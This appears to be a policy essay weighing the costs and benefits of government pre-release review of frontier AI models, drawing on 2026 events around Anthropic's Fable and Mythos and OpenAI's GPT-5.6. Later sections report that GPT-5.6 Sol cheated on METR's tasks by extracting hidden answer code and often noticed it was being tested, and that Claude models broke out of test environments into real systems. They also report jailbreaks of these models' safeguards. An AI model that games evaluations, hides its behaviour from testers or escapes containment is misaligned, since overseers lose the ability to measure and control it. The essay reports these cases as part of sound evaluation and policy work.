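Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters report on the company's prospectus, says that Anthropic listed the June export restrictions among the government actions that could hurt its business. Companies selling shares must disclose such risks to buyers. Anthropic said it had disabled both models for all customers to comply with the restrictions, and warned that the government could take similar action again. It expected such measures to harm its reputation whatever the final outcome. The article gives no estimate of the sales lost in June.

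In the prospectus, Anthropic also warned that its dispute with the Pentagon might lead customers to delay purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*, quotes a warning that Anthropic's views on safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action".

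These warnings only modestly support the case against release review. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) notes that companies routinely warn that policy changes could affect their business, and lawyers have good reason to list every danger they can think of. The warnings also concern a boycott by federal agencies and the sudden removal of a product already on sale, both of which are harsher than a review the company knows about months ahead.

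In its amended filing of 2 November, Anthropic added a warning that it may "imminently" meet its safety policy's definition of AI dramatically accelerating progress, which would trigger extra safety rules, Rijo reports. Kahn reports that OpenAI voluntarily paused parts of its AI training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face, and that some of its largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August. The big developers can evidently survive delays of a few weeks, at least when they choose when to pause.

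### Data centres and the worldwide market

Ball also argues that investors are paying for data centres on the assumption that American companies can sell AI almost everywhere. He writes that nobody is building $100 billion data centres to serve "whatever 100 companies the US government will allow access". SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary* quotes his prediction that the government's approach would "break the AI industry within three to six months".

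That objection is strong against a permanent list of approved customers but weak against a temporary delay. A data centre operates for years, and the owner of a model that spends 30 days in review can still sell the model worldwide on day 31.

Ball's prediction went untested because the government soon relented. On the day his essay appeared, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos to "certain trusted partners", Fortune (2026) reported. Five days later, Fable was available worldwide again, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Building continued, and by November Anthropic had signed commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure.

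Those commitments make a long interruption more dangerous. Rijo describes them as running over the next two decades, which would come to about $860 million a week if spread evenly. Anthropic would owe that money whether or not officials had cleared its newest model. But at the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, more than two years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. A month's wait would be a far greater threat to a smaller developer with one model and little cash.

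People outside the United States would also bear some of the loss. Kahn cites a Financial Times report that the British government was studying what would happen if the country lost access to frontier models. The June restrictions had raised fears that even a short delay could reduce productivity and leave British companies more exposed to AI-enabled attacks. American officials have little reason to consider these losses when they decide how long to delay a model.

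### Users who go without

The public's loss matters most where the delayed model would have prevented harm. Companies use models like Mythos to find flaws in their own code. After the June shutdown, dozens of security executives signed a letter organised by Alex Stamos, the former head of security at Facebook. One of them, Chris Wysopal, co-founder of the software-security company Veracode, told Fortune (2026) that taking the models offline hurts defenders as well as attackers. Kristian Stout, who directs innovation policy at the International Center for Law & Economics, fears that a review could "slow the release of defensive tools Americans will need".

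The usual answer is that a limited release gives defenders a head start. Mowshowitz reports in *The Once And Future Fable #5* that more than 100 American institutions regained access to Mythos in late June. Defenders outside that group, such as a small software firm or a regional hospital, still bear the loss. The head start also doesn't justify the two weeks before, when even the institutions that regained access had none. Anthropic did use the interruption to build a filter for Fable. FutureSearch reports that the filter blocked the known way around Fable's safeguards in more than 99% of cases.

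Stout also doubts that each new model is dangerous enough to need its own review. In the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), he says that models seem to get better at finding software flaws gradually, "not in sudden jumps". If so, reviewing each release adds little safety. But if each new model is only slightly better than the last, defenders also lose little by using the old one for another month. Stout's argument is much stronger when a model is a small advance in hacking but a large one in medicine or programming.

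Ball and David Sacks, who fought the executive order, worry about who gets to use the best models during a long wait. According to Mowshowitz's summary of Ball's essay, Ball thinks that restricting access to frontier AI is incompatible with a democratic republic. His reasoning, according to SmarterX, is that the few organisations that get access will mostly be ones that already have wealth and political power. Sacks wrote that Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, while Sacks and his allies think it is "too powerful to centralize".

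This objection deserves more weight the longer a few institutions have a much better model than everyone else. A month's head start for banks and hospitals probably wouldn't do much harm to a republic, but the executive order sets no limit on how long the trusted-partner stage can last, and a developer can keep using the model internally throughout it.

In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Castro also counts a loss of free expression, comparing AI models to publishing. American law generally lets people publish first and makes them answer for fraud or defamation later. Even the narrow rule that former national security officials must submit their books for review has produced years of disputes. Mowshowitz replies that governments already restrict many things that are as much speech as an AI model is. He also predicts that if courts stopped officials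 from controlling how people use models, the officials would try to stop companies from training them.

### Queues and unwritten standards

In August Sacks called the idea of a federal AI regulator "a DMV for AI", after the US state offices that issue driving licences and are known for long waits. Kahn reports that he predicted "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval". For example, if one team of reviewers needs 30 days for each model and three developers submit models in the same week, the last waits 90 days.

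The present order partly guards against this, because the government's access lasts at most 30 days. An overloaded agency would have to test less thoroughly within that time. The compulsory schemes of Amodei and Hassabis have no such limit, so Sacks's objection applies more strongly to them. A bigger staff would shorten the queue if the government could find the people. Paul Roetzer, the founder of SmarterX, estimates that the country has at most about 500 top AI researchers, and he doubts that any would leave a laboratory for a government job.

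Kahn defends regulation by pointing out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules. That shows an industry can stay competitive under regulation, but not that a regulator will be quick. Sacks also says that China won't accept the same constraints. Kahn answers that China already has stricter rules on labelling AI-generated content, though a labelling rule needn't delay a model's release. Mowshowitz gives a better reply, that China restricts its models more than the United States did when American models were as capable as China's are now. A country with less capable models has less to review, and China may add rules as its models improve.

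Ball's complaint about missing standards is harder to answer. He writes in *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) that nobody, including the administration, knows what a developer must do to get a model cleared. According to Mowshowitz, Ball expected the White House to refuse by default until it had rules. An official who approves a dangerous model may be held responsible for an attack that follows, but few people will notice the benefits lost when he holds a model back. Without a written standard, he can keep delaying approval by asking for more tests.

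Mowshowitz expected approval after some delay, because refusing would be too painful, and he was proved right about Fable within days. One quick approval doesn't prove Ball wrong about the incentive. Mowshowitz also pointed out that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing unit, had been under a stop-work order for most of the June dispute, and a delay is almost entirely a loss when the testers aren't working.

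Uncertainty about how long a review will take adds to the cost of delay. A developer can plan for a 30-day review by scheduling its launch and computer rental around it. Suppose it needs $50 million worth of computing a week to serve a new model. If it knows the wait will last 30 days, it starts paying on day 30. If the wait could end on any day from 0 to 60, with each equally likely, and it wants to be ready from the start, it pays for an average of 30 days of idle computing, or about $214 million. It could instead rent later and risk turning customers away.

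The June export controls were an extreme case. The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* reports Ball's complaint that the government imposed them with about 90 minutes' notice. In *Leviathan Waking* (2026), Ball compares the episode to a country that has never regulated medicines, offers drug companies a voluntary safety check, and then bans a drug indefinitely when some patients fall ill. He couldn't tell who in the administration had raised the alarm, how serious the flaw was, or why Anthropic had not withdrawn the model when asked. One critic told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might now hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions to a similar order.

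All this is a reason to write down the standard and the deadline, and it is a much weaker argument against a review that has both. A fixed wait is still a loss to customers, who get every model late. But most of what went wrong in June would also have happened in a country with no release review, if an official there had emergency powers.

### What the critics would do instead

Castro makes the boldest claim, that approval would slow innovation without improving safety. He wrote in May, before Trump signed the order, when Kevin Hassett was talking about requiring developers to prove their models safe. Castro expects government reviewers to be slow, and notes that new aircraft spend five to nine years in safety review. That is at least 60 times as long as the order's 30 days, so the comparison has little bearing on the present system, though it is a fair warning about an approval system with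 no deadline.

He also thinks approval would become political. Like Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, he has Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in mind. The events of June, a few weeks after he wrote, make this concern hard to dismiss, although the administration didn't need a licensing law to act.

Castro argues that determined attackers will get similar abilities from foreign or open-weight models, just as they could get strong encryption when governments tried to restrict it. Stout draws on the same history, citing the Clipper Chip, a 1990s American proposal for encryption hardware to which the government would hold the keys, as a security measure that could have protected big companies and slowed innovation. But anybody who knows the mathematics can write encryption software, whereas matching a frontier model takes a great deal of money and computing power. Castro's objection therefore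 leaves room for a useful delay, but only until foreign or open-weight models catch up.

Castro wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation more money to test models and develop safeguards against particular dangers. He also wants to "radically improve cybersecurity", since attackers already exploit old and badly written software without advanced AI. He doesn't object to officials seeing models before release, and says the big developers mostly don't either, but he worries about what officials do with that access.

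This is a sensible programme, but it doesn't replace the head start that the trusted-partner stage gives defenders. Castro hasn't shown that this stage adds no safety, because he doesn't show that defenders leave the head start unused or that they could work just as fast with older models.

Ball would rather regulate companies than models. A year earlier, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), he and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that the law should cover large developers, whatever models they make. In his June essay, Ball suggests that each developer publish a safety framework and that private auditors check whether the developer follows it, including when it uses AI to build better AI. The government would certify the auditors, and its security agencies could still run their own tests. Ball was about to join OpenAI when he published the essay, though he said the views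 were his own.

Auditors could do most of this work while a model was still in training, so they needn't delay a finished model. He also argues that developers can only discover many of a model's problems by releasing it widely, with very cautious safeguards at first. Fable is some evidence for this, since outsiders found a way around its safeguards within days of release. But giving those outsiders early access might also have revealed the flaw.

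His plan would remove the routine delay but might leave the hardest decision in place. If an auditor finds a serious breach two days before a launch, somebody still has to decide whether to go ahead.

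## What testers and defenders do with the extra time

A delay before release makes people safer only if somebody uses the extra time. Three American delays in 2026 are documented well enough to check whether anyone did. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the public while selected organisations used it to find and repair flaws in software. The government then forced Anthropic to take two newer models offline, and two weeks later it asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. People did useful work during all three delays, though it is often doubtful that the work needed the delay.

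### Mythos and the shortage of people to fix things

On 7 April, Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, access to Claude Mythos Preview. They were meant to fix important software before other companies had models as good at hacking. In testing, the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, and *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that 99% of them still needed attention.

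Six weeks later the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 10,000 the partners fixed. Mozilla had the clearest success, finding and fixing 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

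Mozilla's engineers could repair their own code. Other open-source software is harder to repair, partly because volunteers often maintain it. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos. For some of the possible flaws it finds, outside security firms try to reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report for the project's maintainers. Anthropic sends most of its reports straight to the maintainers without this check. The maintainers then have to write a patch, and users have to install it.

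Few flaws get through all these steps. Openwall (2026), a security site, preserved Anthropic's count of reports and patches from May, eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* gives the number of candidates, and Anthropic (2026) published the November count:

| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates the models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
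| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6.1% | 12.4% |

The November figures cover all Claude models. A patch counts once the maintainers have released it, even if few users have installed it. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 had gone to maintainers without an outside firm checking them.

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, 63 days after it launched Glasswing. Maintainers had patched roughly 100 open-source flaws by 22 May, the date of the last count before the release, and probably somewhat more by 9 June. The partners had fixed an unknown and perhaps much larger number in their own products. Maintainers did better with the serious open-source flaws, but they had still patched only 75 of the 530 that Anthropic had reported by 22 May.

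The day before Fable's release, Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details. Anthropic's explanation is partly that maintainers, by convention, get 90 days before the finder publishes a flaw. A maintainer who heard about one on 7 April had until 6 July, almost four weeks after Fable came out. Anthropic also misses some patches that maintainers release unannounced.

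But it concedes that its reports were adding to an overloaded system, and some maintainers asked it to slow down. It says a serious bug takes two weeks on average to patch. That average presumably excludes bugs that were still unpatched, which were the great majority.

A longer delay would have allowed more repairs before release, since 532 of the 629 known patches came after 22 May. At that rate, about 23 a week, maintainers would need nearly four years to deal with the 4,458 reports still open in November. This estimate is rough, because some reports are false alarms and Anthropic doesn't see every patch. Still, no plausible release review could last long enough to clear that queue, and paying more people to write patches would help far more than adding another month. Anthropic also seems to think the old timetable is too slow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal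 Security Issues* (2026) reports that the company will cut the disclosure period for serious flaws to 30 days in January 2027.

The security company VulnCheck judges the project much more harshly. In its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity counts only 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's detailed public ledger, 15 more than in September, and compares them with all 37,966 findings. That comparison is unfair because Anthropic had never reported most of those findings to a maintainer. Garrity also takes a jump in duplicate entries as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the same flaws first, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a second copy of one of the company's own findings.

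His point about the quality of the reports is better supported. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 of them. Poireault (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Stenberg had analysed 34 by early November, found that 19 were not vulnerabilities, and confirmed six as minor. Rejecting false alarms uses up part of the head start that maintainers could spend fixing real flaws.

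Garrity also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws he credits to Anthropic, and he concludes that the danger was exaggerated. The number would also be low if defenders had fixed the flaws before attackers could use them, so it is weak evidence for his conclusion.

Anthropic's own figures give a better reason to doubt the value of the delay. Businesses using its Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale. Anthropic says they were fast because they were fixing their own code. The result partly supports Daniel Castro's view that the government could improve cybersecurity without holding back new models. However, models on general sale couldn't find the most sophisticated flaws, where a head start matters most.

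Fable's release didn't end the defenders' head start, either. Its safeguards were meant to block the hacking abilities that Glasswing partners had in Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. A week before the release, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join, many of them in power, water and health care. The public waited nine weeks for a model of this class, while Anthropic kept its most dangerous abilities restricted for longer. If the safeguards hold, this kind of delay deprives the public of less than withholding the whole model would.

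### Fable 5 and the dispute over its safeguards

The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after Fable went on sale. Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards that let them use it to look for software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. The order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities, so it disabled both models for everyone.

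In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. His own access ended at 9:59 that evening.

Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the weakness was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, tricking Fable gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from other models, and taking it offline didn't reduce what they could do.

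Officials still had some reason to worry. The safeguards were supposed to block this use, and they alone kept abilities like those of Mythos from the public. A method that got past them once might, with some work, have allowed more harmful uses. Anthropic answers that it deliberately blocks many harmless requests so that a small breach stays within a safety margin, and that this one did. It also said on 12 June that the government's letter contained no specific details and that officials had given it only verbal evidence.

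Anthropic was judging its own product and had a lot of money at stake, but anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison with weaker models. The company also says that testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that about the old safeguards, the case for a complete shutdown was weak.

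The main result of the interruption was a new classifier, a small AI system that watches Fable's conversations and blocks dangerous requests or answers. Anthropic trained it while working closely with the government. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8. The new classifier interrupts harmless programming work more often. Anthropic reports a success rate of more than 99%, but only against the Amazon technique, so the figure doesn't measure how well Fable would resist the next one.

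Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* (2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

This work does not seem to have required taking Fable offline. The classifier is separate from the model, so Anthropic could have trained it while customers kept using Fable. It plans to keep updating its classifiers as people discover new techniques. The shutdown kept people from exploiting the known weakness in the meantime, but that helped little if cheaper models could do the same thing. The shutdown may also have made the company work faster.

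A more lasting result of the interruption was a draft scale for judging such weaknesses, which Anthropic began writing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much an attacker gains over existing tools, how many kinds of attack the technique helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily other people could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first of these. Such a scale could have prevented much of the argument in June, and the companies could have agreed on it before any model was ready.

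### GPT-5.6 and the thirteen-day preview

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month when two White House offices asked it to limit the release. It was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) reports that officials wanted to give intelligence agencies time to identify threats before criminals and hostile governments got the model.

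On 26 June OpenAI gave about 20 government-approved companies access to GPT-5.6. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been prepared to stagger the release but hadn't expected officials to approve each customer. CAISI then ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Mitchell that the administration had given its approval, and OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. The White House denied approving anything, saying that "no such permission is required or granted".

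Nobody has reported a change to the model itself. Nextgov's *OpenAI’s advanced GPT-5.6 models to be publicly released* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether OpenAI had changed anything, and the company didn't respond to Nextgov's questions. Mitchell's account of the government tests doesn't mention any problems they found.

OpenAI published one report on the model's safety at the start of the preview and another at the public launch in July. The opening summary of the second, *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), includes a point missing from the first, *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). OpenAI says it is taking "a more conservative approach", with cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, that block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. People whose harmless requests get blocked can retry them on a weaker model. OpenAI may have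 tightened these safeguards during the 13 days, or it may only have decided to emphasise them.

The delay gave outside testers 13 more days. Four private firms had been attacking the safeguards since 3 June, and they got 36 days instead of the 23 that a full release on 26 June would have allowed. OpenAI says it dealt with everything they found before launch, but it doesn't say which findings came in the last 13 days.

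The UK AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, looked for universal jailbreaks, which are ways around the safeguards that work on many forbidden requests. OpenAI reports that the institute found some in every round of testing, often within hours, and that they allowed long hacking tasks such as finding flaws and developing attacks. OpenAI worked on blocking each one, but the institute expects further tests to find similar ones.

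The government took Fable offline over a technique that Anthropic calls narrow, and weeks later let OpenAI release GPT-5.6, whose safeguards British testers had broken every time they tried. The contrast suggests that the length of each delay had little to do with how much the tests had found, though there are reasons to treat the two models differently. The British testers could see how the safeguards judged each attempt, which a real attacker couldn't, and in OpenAI's tests GPT-5.6 could not complete attacks on well-defended targets by itself.

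### How much time and help testers get

In 2025 the nonprofit METR, which measures what AI systems can do, received GPT-5 four weeks before its release. The private firms that tested GPT-5.6 by attacking it had about five weeks, and the government had roughly six, counting the month before the preview. These periods are close to the 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows. Developers chose them or officials negotiated them, so they don't establish how long a good test takes.

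The value of extra time depends on what testers are trying to learn. The British institute often needed only hours to show that GPT-5.6's safeguards could fail. Showing that a repair works takes longer, because testers have to attack the new version, report what they find and wait for the next repair. The five weeks that the private firms had suit this work well. Waiting another month after a single round of tests would have achieved much less.

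Testers also need enough staff. CAISI had nominally completed 40 evaluations by May 2026, but that number doesn't show how thorough it was, and because of its stop-work order it can't have been testing for all 19 days of the Fable dispute. For GPT-5.6 it could call on OpenAI's experts, and Anthropic has since promised staff and a "significant compute allocation" for government tests. This help makes reviews faster, but it leaves the government relying on the company under review for staff and computing power.

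Private evaluators depend on developers too. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) discloses that OpenAI had to approve the text before publication and could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". More days of access would not have removed the approval requirement.

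### Problems that more days would not have solved

METR also had trouble measuring GPT-5.6. It normally gives a model software tasks of different lengths to estimate its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

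The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating:

- 11.3 hours if it counted cheating as failure, with a plausible range of 5 to 40 hours
- 71 hours if it threw those attempts out, with a range of 13 to 11,400 hours
- more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. It still judged that the model couldn't fully automate AI research, but it based this on other test scores from OpenAI and the general trend in AI progress. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the result to a scale that reads 130 pounds when you're barefoot and over 3,000 when you wear boots. Another month with the same tests wouldn't help, because METR needs tasks that are harder to cheat on, and it could start building those long before the next model arrives.

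A model that recognises a test is harder to evaluate. The evaluation group Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. OpenAI relays the warning that the model may notice tests less often or may only mention them less often. Running the same test a thousand more times would make the 16% figure more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

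METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6's bad behaviour was so easy to see, because this meant OpenAI would probably notice anything worse. If later models misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, since the models might have learned to hide it. It writes that the absence of such hiding is "impossible to validate in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation paradigm", because outsiders would need deep access to a developer's internal systems. This is a serious problem for the argument that delay gives time for testing, since a reviewer could spend 90 days running today's tests on a model that hides its behaviour and become more confident without learning anything more about it.

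Other problems need more testers or better test environments. Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before it released Fable, yet Amazon's researchers soon got past the safeguards. Amazon was already a Glasswing partner, so Anthropic could have asked it to test Fable before the launch. In the British institute's simulated attack on a company network, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all 32 steps in 7 of 10 attempts, while GPT-5.5 had managed it in 2 of 10. But the simulated network was simpler and smaller than a real company's, so testers would learn little from repeating the exercise about how the model would do against a large company with a good security team.

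Testing can also cause some of the harm it is meant to prevent. During one of the British institute's tests, GPT-5.6 ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert. A 30 July notice on Anthropic's *Security* page describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet from a test environment and got into real systems. Until testers can reliably contain the models they examine, a longer review leaves more time for such incidents to happen.

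## Whether delay moves users and development abroad or to open weights

Opponents of release review often argue that if American officials hold a model back, somebody else will supply one. This argument combines four predictions: users may switch to another model, developers may skip launching in the country with slow rules, developers may move their research abroad, or everybody may stay put while rivals catch up. Evidence for one prediction is little help in judging the others, because a programmer can change models in an afternoon, while moving a data centre takes a company more than a year. A careful study examines skipped markets, though in Europe, and many measurements track how quickly rivals catch up. The evidence on switching is messy, and there is almost none on relocation.

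### Developers that skip a market

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, examines 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It checks whether each model reached the European Union and the United Kingdom later than the United States, or never, and uses public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay or absence.

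The companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. That is about 41 and 26 releases, which roughly add up to the study's 68 cases, so a model delayed or withheld in both places apparently counts twice. GovAI attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation and nine mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for local languages. Meta delayed or withheld the most, about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK.

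Data protection law caused most of the delays, especially where companies had trained models on personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video were affected more than text-only models. The EU and the UK have similar data protection laws, but GovAI thinks the EU enforced its law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act caused delays. However, the Act's provisions on general-purpose models applied only during the last ten months of the study period and were not enforceable until August 2026, after that period had ended.

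Few of the delays kept Europeans from the best model available. The UK got every top-ranked model on time. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while it ranked first, but European programmers could build on the model from the start. Delays also became rarer, and no publicly released model was delayed in the first five months of 2026. GovAI suggests that this was because companies got better at complying and keener to sell widely, and because regulators clarified what the law required. If clearer rules did help, that supports Dean Ball's demand for a written standard.

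In *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, Markeviciute quotes John Lidiard, one of the researchers, asking policymakers to consider delayed access when they design AI rules. That is sound advice for a European regulator, but the study can't show what a licence in a developer's home country would do, because it measures every delay against the American release date. An American rule that held a model back everywhere would show up as no delay. Skipping the United States would also mean giving up the home market for an American company, which skipping the EU does not.

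The European problem also differs from a release review with a deadline, because a company that doubts whether its training data is lawful can't settle the matter by waiting 30 days. And companies that dislike a law have a motive to blame it publicly for a late launch, which may have inflated the figure of 56.

### Users who switch

The suspension of Fable 5 in June gives the best chance to see what users do when they lose an American model. Many programmers reach AI models through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes their requests to the companies that run the models. It publishes how many tokens, or pieces of text, each model handles. *Quantitative Analysis*, a study of the suspension, took these weekly shares of incoming tokens from OpenRouter's data feed. The last row adds up the Chinese companies' shares.

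| Company | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 25.3% | 22.1% |
| Z.ai | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent | 37.9% | 43.1% | 37.2% | 37.0% |
| All listed Chinese companies | 66.8% | 67.6% | 67.2% | 65.8% |

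Fable was on sale from 9 to 12 June, was then suspended, and came back on 1 July. Z.ai, a Chinese company, released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 within days of the suspension. *Quantitative Analysis* concludes that GLM took most of the 3.1 percentage points that Anthropic lost after the week of Fable's launch.

The same data give little support to that conclusion. Fable's launch had raised Anthropic's share, and the loss is 1.5 points when measured from the week before the launch. OpenRouter was also growing so fast that Anthropic's traffic there rose from about 4.6 trillion tokens in that week to about 5.6 trillion in the last week of June. Google lost more of its share than Anthropic did over the month, though nobody had suspended its models. The Chinese companies' combined share hardly changed, so Z.ai may have taken users mainly from its Chinese competitors.

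The zero shares listed for Z.ai are also wrong. According to the study's own daily figures, an older GLM model was handling about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, or nearly 2% of the total. The other shares in those weeks add up to almost 100% without Z.ai, so the percentages probably leave out some companies, and small changes between weeks may mean nothing.

A good new model at a low price attracts users whether or not a rival is offline. *Quantitative Analysis* cites an estimate from the research organisation RAND that Chinese models' share of the world market rose from 3% to 13% within two months of the release of DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, when no American model was under suspension. GLM-5.2 would probably have gained users in June even if Fable had been available, and the figures don't show how much of the gain was due to Fable's absence.

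Chinese models had overtaken American ones on OpenRouter well before the suspension. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026) puts the Chinese companies' share at about 2% in mid-2025. By mid-April 2026, their models handled more than half of the tokens going to the nine biggest suppliers, according to Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026). Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, reports that Chinese companies held the top four places in the week before his article of 16 June. Price explains much of their lead. DeepSeek charged $3.48 for a million tokens of output from its V4 Pro model, while Anthropic charged $50 for Fable. Sacra also describes programmers moving their easier tasks to cheaper models.

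The weekly series ends two days before Fable's return, so it doesn't show whether users came back. While GPT-5.6 was still in limited release, the news site Forkast gave later figures of 46.4% of tokens for Chinese models and 35.7% for American ones. But it credits 13.9% to Alibaba, which *Quantitative Analysis* doesn't list, so the difference between the two sources doesn't show that the Chinese share fell. Anthropic's revenue, which grew strongly between May and August, is better evidence that the company did not lose many customers permanently.

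OpenRouter's customers are also unrepresentative, since many large companies buy directly from the developer. Codesota warns that counting tokens understates suppliers whose tokens cost 10 to 30 times as much. Few customers can have built much on a model that had been on sale for three days, a point *Quantitative Analysis* attributes to the research firm Forrester. Most of Anthropic's users could go back to the older Claude models they had been using that month.

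A review before launch should drive away fewer users than a suspension does, because nobody yet depends on the model. The larger risk is that buyers stop trusting American supply. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told Gordon that companies and governments would explore models from elsewhere until Washington explained its criteria. *Quantitative Analysis* quotes another analyst, Poe Zhao, who expected "partial routing, not overnight replacement", meaning that programmers would add GLM-5.2 to the models they already used. That seems the most likely effect of a short delay, and it would make later switching easier.

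People who did move to GLM-5.2 got a model with fewer protections and, at least for hacking, less ability. The government's testers at CAISI judged it significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it. These shortcomings are acceptable for a bank's programmers, but an attacker would probably prefer such a model even if Fable were on sale, so the delay would not be his reason for choosing it.

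### How far behind the followers are

The follower lag determines how long the leading American models keep their lead, and estimates of it vary. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, measures it with an index that combines many general tests. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. On these tests it matched Fable 5, which the government forced offline in June.

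The 93 days include 29 days in which Kimi's weights were already public. Moonshot published them on 4 November, 64 days after Fable 5.1 came out. The 64-day figure is the right one for judging a review, because it counts the days until anyone could download an equivalent. The gap is shorter for customers who don't mind using Moonshot's servers, since they could use the model from 23 October, 52 days after Fable 5.1 came out (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

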